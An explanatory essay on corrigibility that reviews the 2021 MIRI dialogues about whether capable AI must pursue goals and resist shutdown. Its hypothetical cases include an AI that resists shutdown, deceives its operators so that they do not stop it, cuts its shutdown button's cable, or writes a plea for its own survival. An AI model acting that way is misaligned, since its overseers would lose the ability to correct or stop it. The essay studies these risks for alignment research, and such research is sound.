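# Capable AI that does not pursue goals, as a reply to the claim that corrigibility is unnatural

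## Corrigibility and the argument that it runs against goal-seeking thought

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its operators shut it down or change it. A corrigible system does not resist correction, manipulate the people who might order it, or try to get itself shut down. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their builders intend. People want corrigibility because the builders will probably get something wrong, and they can fix the mistake only if the system tolerates correction.

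The usual example of corrigibility is a button that switches the system off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The familiar danger is an agent that stops people from pressing the button, but an agent that presses it itself is useless, and one that frightens its operators into pressing it is both useless and dangerous. The competence requirement rules out systems that meet the other conditions only because they do nothing. Some writers use "corrigibility" more broadly, for an AI that also repairs its own safety equipment and builds only correctable successors, but the button is enough to show the difficulty.

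Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invented the concept of corrigibility and expects it to be very hard to achieve in a powerful AI. He calls it "anti-natural" because he thinks it conflicts with what makes a mind effective, and that ordinary training therefore won't produce it by default. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed him on whether this is true of every capable AI or only of those that pursue goals.

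### The dialogues of late 2021

The exchange took place mostly in chat rooms that MIRI set up between September and November 2021, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an index to the collection, lists Ngo at OpenAI and Rohin Shah, a later participant, at DeepMind. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated and wrote long notes between sessions. Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked on 5 and 8 September, and their discussion ended on 4 October, according to MIRI. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed many of the same topics from 6 November (*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, 2022). The last transcripts came out at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 newsletter* (2022).

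Early in the first Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky says that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) exists and can scale to dangerous levels, he expects that at best a few groups will have it to themselves for three months to two years. After that, he expects too many people to have it, and one of them to increase its power until it destroys the world. He therefore thinks somebody must use an early AGI to perform a "pivotal act", his term for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building a world-ending AI. His usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI systems. He does not plan to do this, and says it would be easier to align an AI to perform the act he has in mind. The example indicates how powerful the AI must be, which matters a good deal to his argument.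 He reasons that if people could manage a pivotal act unaided, they could do it now.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in the dialogues as his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's questions and would have given different answers to someone else's. He repeated the request in November, when Shah's draft summary used that phrase. Soares added that Yudkowsky sees the points about goal-seeking as background facts, and that the discussion stayed on them because people in their circle kept disagreeing. Refuting the argument about goal-seeking would therefore not refute his other reasons for pessimism.

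### Searching for outcomes

Consequentialist cognition means choosing outputs by searching for those that lead to a certain outcome. In Yudkowsky's most abstract version, one function maps an input *x* to its result, a second function scores that result, and the search looks for an *x* that makes *score(result(x))* large. For a chess program, *x* is a move and the score is an estimate of the chance of winning. For a cat, *x* is a pattern of muscle movements, and catching a mouse scores well. The outward sign of this kind of cognition is that different starting points lead to the same end, as when a person placed in different environments gets food in each.

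Consequentialism in this sense differs from the ethical theory of the same name, which says that the rightness of an act depends on its results. A chess program can search for winning moves without any ethical theory, and a moral philosopher can firmly hold the theory and still plan badly. The search also need not look like deliberation. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky includes habits tuned by past success and failure, so he finds fragments of consequentialism throughout a cat's behavior. At times he attributes consequentialism to the plan rather than to the mind that produced it.

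### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky gave the argument in pieces, and Soares joined several of them together in notes of 12 September. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Hard tasks, pivotal acts among them, need plans that hold their course against obstacles.
2. The AI systems that first produce such plans will do so by a general search for outcomes.
3. To that search, shutdown or redirection by humans is one more obstacle.
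4. An exemption for human correction therefore has to go in against the grain, and ordinary training will not put it there.

Soares supports the first premise by elimination. If a short series of dumb actions could save the world, people could simply carry it out. That leaves long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes whatever goes wrong. He imagines a plan for a start-up that succeeds virtually every time someone follows it. Such a plan has to include ways of spotting and dealing with competitors, because otherwise it would work only when nobody competes.

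The second premise is about what training finds first. A difficult problem breaks into many subproblems, and a training process could in principle solve each one separately. Yudkowsky expects it to find sooner a set of patterns that work together and carry over from one subproblem to the next. In his example, a system that has learned to drive red cars will be very close to driving blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

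Choices "work together" here when they look as if they serve one consistent set of preferences. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. Training that punishes this kind of waste pushes a system towards consistent choices. Theorems in decision theory connect that consistency with maximising expected utility, where a utility function assigns each outcome a number. Ngo doubted how much we can learn from this abstraction about systems only a little above human level, since humans are intelligent and constantly depart from it. Yudkowsky answered that the departures already start to fade around the level of Einstein or John von Neumann, but a few famous physicists and mathematicians are thin evidence for that claim.

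### The laser

For the third premise, Soares compares a plan to a laser beam, which can hit a small, distant target because its photons travel in step. Fog would scatter the beam and a mirror would deflect it, so a plan that reliably reaches its goal must include ways to refocus through fog and correct for mirrors. In this comparison, shutting the AI down is like adding fog, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. The builders want a plan that overcomes every other such obstacle but still lets the operators shut the AI down or change its goal.

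Yudkowsky commented "GOOD ANALOGY", in capitals. To him, the analogy conveyed why corrigibility is contrary to powerful planning and not merely independent of it. Builders could make the planner first and add corrigibility later, without much harm to either, if the two were independent. But if they are contrary, every improvement in getting around obstacles also makes the system better at getting around its operators.

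A guided missile corrects for wind and still responds to an abort signal because its engineers kept the signal separate from the correction system. This does not settle whether a general search would do the same. Unlike an autopilot, a general search can represent the abort circuit and the officer at the switch as parts of the world that affect the result. Premise 3 depends on the search representing them this way.

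Shah disputed the fourth premise. People can only train for deference in settings where the AI is too weak to hurt or fool them, and a pivotal act lies far outside those settings. Yudkowsky expected the planning ability to carry over and the corrigibility to fail. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah granted that there was no particular reason to think the result safe, but he saw no huge reason to think it unsafe, and would not be shocked if an AI learned the right lesson from the harmless cases alone. He also reversed the car example, pointing out that nobody would accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason why one trait should generalise and the other should not. When Shah asked for one, Yudkowsky cited the anti-naturalness argument and MIRI's record of failure.

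### The search for a shutdown utility function

MIRI tried to find a sensible generalisation of expected utility that would describe an AI that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them do so. It failed, and so did workshop attendees from outside MIRI. Yudkowsky recalls a roomful of people spending several days on increasingly complicated proposals, all of which the others rejected.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the recurring problem. Suppose an AI's utility function has two parts. One rewards the task as long as nobody presses the shutdown button, and the other rewards switching off once somebody has. If the AI expects 10 points with the button unpressed and 4 with it pressed, it gains 6 points by keeping the button unpressed, and the easiest way to do that may be to hide from its operators or mislead them. If the numbers are swapped, it has an equally strong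 incentive to press the button or scare somebody into pressing it. Setting both numbers at 10 removes the incentive, but only until circumstances change. If a setback lowers the expected value of the task to 7, shutdown is worth 3 points more, and the AI again has an incentive to get the button pressed.

A more refined scheme keeps recalculating the reward the AI would expect if the button were not pressed, and gives it exactly that much when the button is pressed. This makes the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to keep the button working. For example, if the button's cable lies across the shortest route to the AI's goal, the AI will cut the cable.

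One small institute and its guests looked for a solution and failed, which is modest evidence that none exists. Thornley's three theorems are stronger evidence. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up other things they value to do so. But the theorems apply only to agents that meet those conditions, and Thornley offers the results as a guide for people looking for solutions, who can ask which condition to drop.

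Yudkowsky says in the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript that MIRI's exercises only work inside an expected-utility framework. He complains that people who watch every attempt fail then propose an AI that is good at things without any explicit utilities. He thinks they confuse the notation with the underlying structure, which would have the same effect even if nobody wrote down a number. He also scorns outsiders who publish solutions, and parodies one such solution as a system that learns only from situations it has already been in, cannot imagine new ones, and so never learns to avoid a shutdown that its training left out. He says this trivially fails to scale to powerful agents. Still, such a system would leave the shutdown button alone because it does not plan, and how much it could do is an open question.

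Shah also tried keeping the utility function and choosing one with deference built in. The model was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the AI treats what humans want as unknown and learns about it from their behaviour. Such an AI asks questions and is careful with irreversible steps. But it stops listening once it has learned enough, and Shah agreed that it would then not let people shut it down. Shah argued that by then it should know what they want. Soares replied that corrigibility is for the case where it doesn't, because its makers got the learning scheme wrong. Soares seems right on that narrow point, because an AI that accepts correction only until it is confident gives no protection if it is confident and wrong.

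### "By default"

Yudkowsky does not claim that corrigible minds are impossible, and he says that his model of intelligence rules out very little. He tells Ngo that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. He also corrected Ngo's summaries to make clear that he was describing defaults. He wanted "is by default" where Ngo had written that the search process "is so general", and he changed "it'll be very hard to" into "I don't currently see how to". Based on those days at the workshop, he claims more than a weak default for the shutdown problem, but still only a default.

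His claim is therefore about which systems people will build first, with the methods they have and the little time he thinks they will get. This makes it hard to refute by reasoning alone, because a counterexample has to be a design that training would plausibly produce, not merely a conceivable one. The systems that training has produced since 2021 also count as evidence for or against the claim.

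### Which premise each alternative denies

One reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI can be highly competent without pursuing outcomes, so his argument need not apply to it. The reply has three versions, each rejecting a different premise. Defenders of pattern-completers, systems whose competence comes from predicting or continuing patterns in their training data, reject premise 2. They argue that the ability is real but does not come from a general search for outcomes. Defenders of rule-followers, which judge actions by their kind (obedient, honest, forbidden) and not only by their results, reject premise 4. Ngo found it just as plausible for a mind to have obedience as its rough goal as to have paperclips, and if so, deference is not unnatural for such a mind. Task-bounded planners do search, but only within a limited task, time span or hypothetical situation. Their defenders reject premise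 3, arguing that the search never considers the planner's own shutdown.

All three forms leave premise 1 unchallenged, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it in their answer. They argue that a system that truly escapes the argument will do too little powerful work to matter.

The reply also has a gap, because lacking goals is not the same as being corrigible. Soares gives three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It may be corrigible; it may be incorrigibly pursuing what is good; or it may be pursuing something else and have worked out that giving in is better than risking a shutdown. A system without goals would add a fourth reason, which is that it has no stake in whether it is corrected. Such a system could still interfere with correction. A text predictor asked to continue a story in which an AI faces shutdown may write a moving plea for the AI's life, because its training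 data contain such pleas. The plea could sway an operator even though nothing in the system aims at survival. Thornley's second condition, that the agent should not try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, does not rule out a system that prevents this without trying. Defenders of the reply therefore have to show not only that a premise of the argument fails, but also that their system leaves its operators free to correct it while it does demanding work.

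## Is the goal-seeking in the mind or in the plan?

Pattern-completers, rule-followers and task-bounded planners all work differently inside from the AI Yudkowsky fears. Yudkowsky argues that these differences don't matter, because anything that produces a workable plan for a hard task is already doing consequentialist work, since the plan steers the world to an outcome. If he is right, a powerful planner without goal-seeking is a contradiction in terms, and none of the three can be both powerful and free of goal-seeking.

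The word "goal-directed" covers several properties here. A river is a weak outcome pump, meaning something that reliably makes a particular outcome happen, whatever its inner workings. Its water reaches the same mouth wherever in the basin the rain falls, though the river represents nothing and searches for nothing. A satnav does search, because it compares routes to an address and picks the fastest, but it gets nobody there unless someone follows its directions. The directions are goal-directed in a third sense, because a driver who follows them will arrive, even if the same directions came from an old letter.

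A person who works out a route and then walks it has all three properties: they reliably get there, they search for a way, and they have a plan that works. Because these properties so often occur together, it is easy to prove one and then assume another without proof.

### A time machine with no mind

The stock example of a dangerous AI is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In the first Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky suggests imagining it as a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If one output leads to a thousand paperclips, and another kills the programmers and leads to a billion, it emits the second. The machine has no malice or even beliefs. Yudkowsky says it is a fact about reality, not about the psychology of paperclip maximisers, that killing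 the programmers yields more paperclips.

Yudkowsky got the idea from a story he wrote but never published, about time travel in a universe where history has to be consistent. The time loop in the story kills the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have prevented the trip. Nobody plans their deaths. He already had two examples of powerful optimisation, human intelligence and natural selection, and he says this third one made him understand the general notion.

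The time machine thought experiment shows that a system can be dangerous without an inner life, but it assumes both a target and a perfect method of hitting it. Yudkowsky agrees that the machine is far stronger than any superintelligence, since it could pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery. He uses it mainly to stop people from imagining a stupid AI. If a person can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, a superintelligent maximiser will get at least that many. This helps people reason about maximisers, but it is not evidence that every system able to do hard work selects its outputs as the time machine does.

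### The cat and its visual cortex

Ngo gave the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that seems to recognise patterns rather than search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that it is no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. In his view, a cat as a whole does search for movements that will catch a mouse.

Ngo then tried to locate the search between the parts of the brain that see and the parts that move. Yudkowsky thought it was more spread out. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments take place all over its brain, and the cat later uses the adjusted patterns without necessarily searching. These patterns all help it catch mice because past hunts shaped them, and evolution shaped how the brain learns from hunts. Someone who inspected the neurons one by one would find no consequentialism, but would be wrong to conclude that the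 cat had none. The visual cortex is outside this process only to the extent that failed hunts leave it unchanged.

This is a good argument against the quick defence that pattern-completers merely look things up. The search may have happened earlier, during training, and its results may remain as habits.

But the cat example also supports Ngo's argument. A cat's habits work on mice and not on much else. Yudkowsky says that humans do more explicit searching, which is part of why they have spaceships and cats do not. So by his own account, it matters a lot whether a system searches as it acts or relies on the results of an old search, at least for what it can do in situations unlike its training.

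### "Nonwet water"

Ngo asked why a planning system can't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, if a visual cortex can be non-consequentialist about which objects it recognises. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that if people train an AI by rewarding plans they like, they may get one that aims at plans people will like, whether or not the plans are good.

Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI would still be steering towards an outcome, people pressing "approve", but he set that problem aside and supposed that training delivers exactly what its designers asked for. Even then, he argued, the system's plans lead, when people follow them, to outcomes that score high on some measure, so a non-consequentialist planner is "nonwet water". He said the work is consequentialist, not the system that does it. When an imaginary listener proposed plans that do not lead to high-scoring outcomes,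 Yudkowsky replied that the listener may as well lie on the ground twitching at random.

Soares turned this into two theses in his notes of 12 September. The first is that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the cognition. He argues that a start-up plan that succeeds virtually every time would be frightening even if nothing agent-like wrote it, because it would have to contain things like superhuman methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. He adds that people are more likely to use a system that replans as it goes than a single finished document, but he counts that arrangement as a plan too, even if humans re-evaluate each step.

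According to the second thesis, a plan good enough to work is pretty consequentialist in practice. Soares imagines pressing a large language model of the time for a detailed plan to save the world. The plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions, and include steps that undo one another. He says the parts of a plan without these faults work together, and the plan succeeds exactly to the extent that they do. He compares this to forming an accurate picture of a maze. Whatever you think you are doing, the picture will match the maze only to the extent that evidence about the real walls shaped it.

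Soares says the maze claim should feel fairly tautological, which limits what anyone can conclude from the comparison. If "consequentialist" just means "has parts that work together towards a result", then every good plan qualifies, including a good plan for an orderly shutdown. Yudkowsky also cares about the process that produces the plan, so it still matters how that process works. When Ngo suggested an AI that outputs only a short, high-level plan, Yudkowsky replied with a one-line program that tells Ngo to go and save the world. That program is perfectly safe. He explained that the danger lies in how much work the system had to do to come up with the plan. If two systems printed the same words, one after no thought and the other after modelling much of the world, he would fear only the second.

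### Doing the reasoning and being the agent

Ngo said that a system can do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. It does the reasoning if it can work out which actions would achieve a goal, and it is a consequentialist if it also uses that skill to choose its own actions, including what to say, to achieve its goals.

A chess commentator can find White's best move, then Black's best reply, without trying to win for either side. Her analysis may be as deep as the players'. If somebody passed her moves to White, Black would lose as surely as to a grandmaster, and in that respect Yudkowsky is right that the source of a plan makes no difference. But unlike the players, she has no stake in the game continuing until one side wins, so her analysis has not failed if the organisers cut the broadcast.

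Yudkowsky granted that such a system would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but he thought people would greatly overestimate the benefit, because a small change can turn a planner that only solves hypothetical problems into one that acts on the real world. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah summarised him as saying that misaligned optimisation is dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted the goal. Yudkowsky called the notion confused and said he would rather not use the word "agent" at all. That is reasonable advice when discussing what a plan will do to the world, but it helps less with corrigibility, where people want to know what the system will do to those who try to switch it off.

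### What the fruit trades prove

The second thesis rests on coherence theorems, which link consistent choices to expected utility. In Yudkowsky's version of the wasteful fruit trades, a trader swaps five apples for two oranges, then swaps the two oranges for four apples. A trader who starts with twenty apples can repeat this sixteen times before having only four left, too few for another round.

Suppose an orange is worth *r* apples to the trader. Giving five apples for two oranges makes sense only if *r* is at least 2.5, and giving two oranges for four apples makes sense only if *r* is at most 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so a trader who sticks to a single exchange rate will refuse at least one of the trades and keep the apple.

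The theorems extend this idea to gambles. In the best-known one, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles obey a few axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One axiom requires that the agent can compare any two options, and another rules out circular preferences.

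Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain how a mind could be coherent without any explicit utilities. People who reason correctly about numbers reach conclusions that are true of all numbers, though nobody has checked each step against every number. Small, local habits of correct reasoning add up to a global pattern. He argues that locally consistent pieces of a mind likewise add up to an imperfect shadow of a utility maximiser.

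### The twitching robot

Shah had argued in a 2018 essay, three years before the dialogues, that the theorems do not show that a capable AI must pursue goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot might do nothing but twitch. A utility function could assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it is disposed to make, and 0 to every other history. The robot would always get 1, the highest possible score, so it would maximise expected utility.

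The same trick makes the fruit trader a utility maximizer too. If its utility function favors histories that contain those trades, the trader is getting exactly what it prefers, even though it loses apples. The trades are wasteful only if the trader cares about how much fruit it ends up with, and that assumption isn't part of the theorems, so whoever applies them has to add it.

On Shah's construction, even lying on the ground twitching, which Yudkowsky offered as the one alternative to optimisation, counts as optimisation. The construction is a bigger problem for the link to corrigibility. One can write down a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which the AI obeys every shutdown order and 0 to the rest, so coherence alone cannot rule out a corrigible agent. Shah alluded to the twitching robot again in the dialogues. He also described MIRI's old project as a search for corrigibility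 with a utility function that is "not-terribly-complicated", and without some such condition the project would have been trivial.

Yudkowsky's case therefore rests on simplicity. He expects training to first find utility functions that are simple and useful across many kinds of problem. In another conversation with Ngo later in September, he argued that evolution trained humans to run around the savannah, but they were able to reach the moon because the coherence in a human brain is much simpler than the brain itself, and simple patterns carry over widely. That may be true, but it is a claim about learning that coherence theorems do not establish.

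Thornley has since challenged the theorems on different grounds, arguing in 2023 that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. The argument depends on dropping the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers an apple and a coin to an apple alone, but has no settled preference between an orange and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the orange would need the same utility as both the apple with the coin and the apple alone. A trader could try to exploit this by offering the orange for the apple and coin, and then the apple alone for the orange, leaving the agent a coin poorer. The agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, so it would refuse the second swap.

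Defenders of coherence can answer that such an agent will often do better, by its own standards, if it settles its open preferences in advance, and that training may push it to do so. They may be right, but this is also a prediction about what training does, and people can argue about it only by looking at training.

### Does the abstraction predict anything?

Ngo's more basic complaint was that "consequentialism" in Yudkowsky's sense is too loosely defined to predict anything. He thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, by putting great weight on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI would redesign itself into ever more capable versions. AI then became much more capable without it, largely because companies trained big networks with increasing computing power.

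Yudkowsky answered that the old argument was sound but concerned a later stage, and that a duller route to progress had come first. He compared himself to a company founder who worries about serving a million users but fails because he cannot hire enough programmers to build the app. Ngo replied that such arguments always depend on the hidden premise that nothing else will happen first and make them much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed. The argument about consequentialism depends on the same premise, which Ngo in effect rejects because he expects very useful AI to arrive before the laser-like kind.

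Ngo then asked for successful predictions made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence, and said the theory also predicts that people who want money will look for ways round a regulation that stops them making it. Ngo didn't count these because everybody already knew them. Yudkowsky compared this to refusing to credit evolutionary psychology with predicting that people enjoy sex. He said there are only two big data points for general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and everyone has to reason from those. Ngo thought having so little data made the lack of successful predictions more worrying.

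They continued in written comments, which *Shah and Yudkowsky* reproduces. Ngo wrote that when Yudkowsky derived something from consequentialism, he was about as persuaded as if the investor George Soros had derived it from his theory of reflexivity. He could not tell whether consequentialism was a crisp concept or an evocative metaphor. If Yudkowsky could not convey the concept, Ngo would have accepted impressive predictions as a substitute. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because nobody judges calculus by whether it predicts a new planet. The relevant question there is how we know that planets move in ways that calculus describes, and he thought Ngo should likewise ask how we know that real AIs will come out close to the abstraction.

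The answer is fair to calculus, but I don't think it meets the complaint about consequentialism, because Yudkowsky stretches the concept when he uses it. Ngo mentioned the human instinct not to kill, which people seldom experience as a means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that humans have poor insight into their own consequentialist structure. But if an instinct counts as consequentialist because evolution shaped it for its results, then anything shaped by training seems to count too, and we can't use a concept that fits every trained system to predict which of them will fight their operators.

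Yudkowsky made one prediction that could be proved wrong. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and paths by how likely they are, then roughly multiply the two to divide its resources between conflicting plans. In 2021, no AI was general enough to test this.

### From steering to resisting shutdown

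Even if Soares is right that any plan able to hit a distant target must correct for obstacles, treating the AI's shutdown as one of those obstacles is a separate step. His own example of a start-up plan shows this. If an AI wrote the plan on Monday and its operators deleted the AI on Tuesday, the founder who followed the plan would still get rich, because the plan has to correct for competitors but not for the loss of its author.

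The step looks better if the AI stays on to run the company and replans every day, which Soares thinks is more realistic. Switching it off then does interrupt the plan. But whether the AI guards against being switched off depends on how it scores its options. In a made-up example, an honest strategy succeeds 90% of the time if the operators leave it alone, but they stop it 20% of the time, so it succeeds 72% of the time overall. A deceptive strategy succeeds 85% of the time if left alone, because hiding things from the operators takes effort, but they stop it only 1% of the time, so it succeeds about 84% of the time overall. An AI that scores strategies by overall success will choose deception, while one that scores them by success in the cases where the operators let it continue will choose honesty. Both AIs can be equally good at dealing with competitors.

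The argument therefore also needs the premise that whatever selects the plan counts being stopped by humans as a failure and can consider ways of preventing it. Scoring plans only on the cases where humans don't stop the AI removes its reason to resist, without making it any worse at getting round other obstacles. Such an AI still isn't fully corrigible, because it is indifferent to the shutdown button and may cut the button's cable for convenience.

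Yudkowsky and Soares accept the premise as a default. Soares says that the theorems do not constrain what a coherent plan aims at. They worry because almost any outcome in the world is easier to reach if nobody interferes, and because nothing inside the system cleanly separates solving the problem from managing the people around it. For the paperclip time machine, both are just outputs that lead to paperclips. Ngo agreed that the difference is not fundamental, but thought that training might lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He is surely right about that example, but it does not show that training cannot reduce that share to zero.

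Shah asked whether Soares or Yudkowsky, given enough extra intelligence, would be unable to write a plan that helps an alien civilisation and stays corrigible to the aliens. Soares said he would be capable of helping aliens but would not be motivated to. Yudkowsky answered with the Babyeaters, a fictional species that eats its own young. He said he knew what it would mean to help them corrigibly and would do it if some higher being paid him enough. Without payment he would not want to help, because he would rather the babies lived.

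Both answers include the concession that corrigible plans exist and that a powerful mind could find them. Shah drew the natural conclusion that the danger requires whatever produces the plan to be badly motivated. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building nanomachines is dangerous whatever its source, which he considered obviously false. He now understood him to mean only that reading a plan before carrying it out gives little protection against a superintelligence that chose the plan partly to convince its readers. Shah accepts that an AI with a bad goal would resist correction, but he doubts that training will produce a bad goal by default.

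Soares replied that aiming the optimiser is the hard part. He would consider the problem mostly solved if he were given a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for corrigibly reaching a given goal. This is a much weaker claim than the comparison to nonwet water, because he allows that such a planner could exist and disputes only whether anyone can train one. The answer may well differ between a system that completes patterns, one that follows rules and one that plans within a bounded task.

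## Systems that complete patterns

A pattern-completer gets its competence from predicting or continuing patterns in its training data. The main examples are language models. In their basic training, a program shows a neural network the start of a passage that a person wrote, and the network gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.1 for 90%. After many repetitions, the network can also write. A program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the network predict again.

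This procedure doesn't score outcomes in the world, so a language model seems to offer a way to do very hard tasks without a general search for outcomes. Yudkowsky's second premise was that the first AIs able to do such tasks will do them by that kind of search.

### GPT-3 as evidence

Ngo made this case with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that a system trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue their goals. It could therefore understand the world much better than people and still be much less "agentic", a word he admitted was vague. GPT-3 could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Ngo would have been significantly less optimistic if AIs had been unable to reason at all without training in complex environments by reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever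 behaviour earned a high score.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they both reason and pursue goals. Ngo attributed this largely to their history. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving, and evolution gave them emotions and reward signals that made them good at it. In his view, people want to take over the world mainly because it is very similar to taking over the tribe. He thought that without those drives we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He also pointed to a bottleneck that neural networks don't have. The human genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to work out the world again, which makes humans better at unfamiliar tasks and, in his terms, more agentic.

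Yudkowsky agreed with most of this and called the point about the genome indisputable. He didn't think people want power only because they evolved to do similar things, and Ngo said he didn't think so either. Yudkowsky then said that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

They also agreed, more or less, about GPT-3. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", very unlike anything natural selection built. Ngo replied that this was one of his reasons for hope, because an AI that comes about so differently from a human may be intelligent without being agentic. But Yudkowsky suspected that stacking more layers would not be enough to produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI, because he took what Ngo called "not agentic" as a sign that training had not reached deep enough problem-solving patterns.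 He added that people can make MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by planning, search further ahead, but they can't do this with GPT-3. He expected the AI that kills everyone to have a setting like MuZero's.

### Red cars, blue cars and handaxes

Yudkowsky didn't define "deep", and said he had never had much luck explaining what these patterns are. He and Ngo roughly agreed on a test for "shallow", which is whether the system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that GPT-4, which did not exist yet, might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two abilities are very close. By that test, the language models of 2021 were already less shallow than his description of GPT-3 suggests.

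Deep patterns carry over from one kind of problem to another. Early humans reasoned about chipping stone handaxes and about each other, and their descendants reuse that reasoning to prove theorems. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to prove hard theorems would be closer to being able to make handaxes and manipulate people than Ngo imagined. His example was an AI that drives red cars well. Its builders could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving blue cars out of its training would not be enough to make it unable to drive them.

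When Ngo suggested that an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, Yudkowsky used the car analogy again. He said the AI might never need to model itself, just as a driver of red cars never needs to drive a blue one, but it would still be able to if its thinking turned that way.

The comparison with cars makes the argument look stronger than it is, because everybody already knows that a car's color makes no difference to driving it. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether proving a theorem and manipulating an engineer are that similar. The comparison is also about abilities, and an AI that could outwit its operators would still need something that led it to do so.

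Yudkowsky connects ability to goal pursuit by arguing that the deep patterns themselves involve goals. Human mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones, and he thought a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. But he allowed that this outer program might be powerful without being reflective. He even thought it possible that a shallow mind with enough memorised patterns and search could prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. So on his own account, some searches are confined to mathematics and do not represent the system's operators.

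Each man also suspected the other of a bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo said that people who don't know how abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be too ready to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Ignorance of the mechanisms therefore doesn't favour either side. Yudkowsky believed he had a more detailed picture than Ngo, but he would not publish a list of what GPT-like systems lack, since it might help somebody build AGI. That is reasonable if he is right about the danger, but it means others can't check his picture.

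### From memorising to understanding

Ngo set out his view in notes of 25 September, which a later transcript, also called Ngo and Yudkowsky, reproduces with comments. He thought that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them more abstractly and inferring some parts from others. For example, there are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, and a network could memorise all the sums. With six-digit numbers there are about 810 billion, and learning how to add is much more efficient. Ngo argued that when the patterns come from the real world, the same pressure gradually produces a model of the world. He admitted that his view deserved less credit because he had adopted it after the GPT models appeared, and had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before then.

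Ngo expected Yudkowsky to point to humans as proof that a sharp change must happen at some point. He doubted that our underlying way of thinking has changed much since we split from chimpanzees, because our brains are so similar and evolution had so little time. He thought chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but had not been selected for developing technology, because they lacked an accumulating culture that would have made it useful. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect them to make a sudden leap from acquiring it. Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, found it plausible that predicting the world is more similar to influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science. If so, a good predictor may be close to being a good manipulator, even without a sharp change.

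Yudkowsky replied that one could accept the continuum and still doubt that GPT-like designs would reach human depth. Earlier designs had failed to learn patterns that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT, later learned, and he said the transformer might fail on others. Later models don't clearly settle this, because their developers trained them with RL as well as prediction.

Shah agreed with Ngo on this point. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he expected heuristics to smoothly get "less and less shallow" until they produced the kind of plans Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between a large collection of heuristics and real planning.

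Gradual progress inside a system can look abrupt from outside. Carl Shulman noted in the margin of Ngo's document that making fewer errors at each step could have outsized effects on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 37% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in about 90%.

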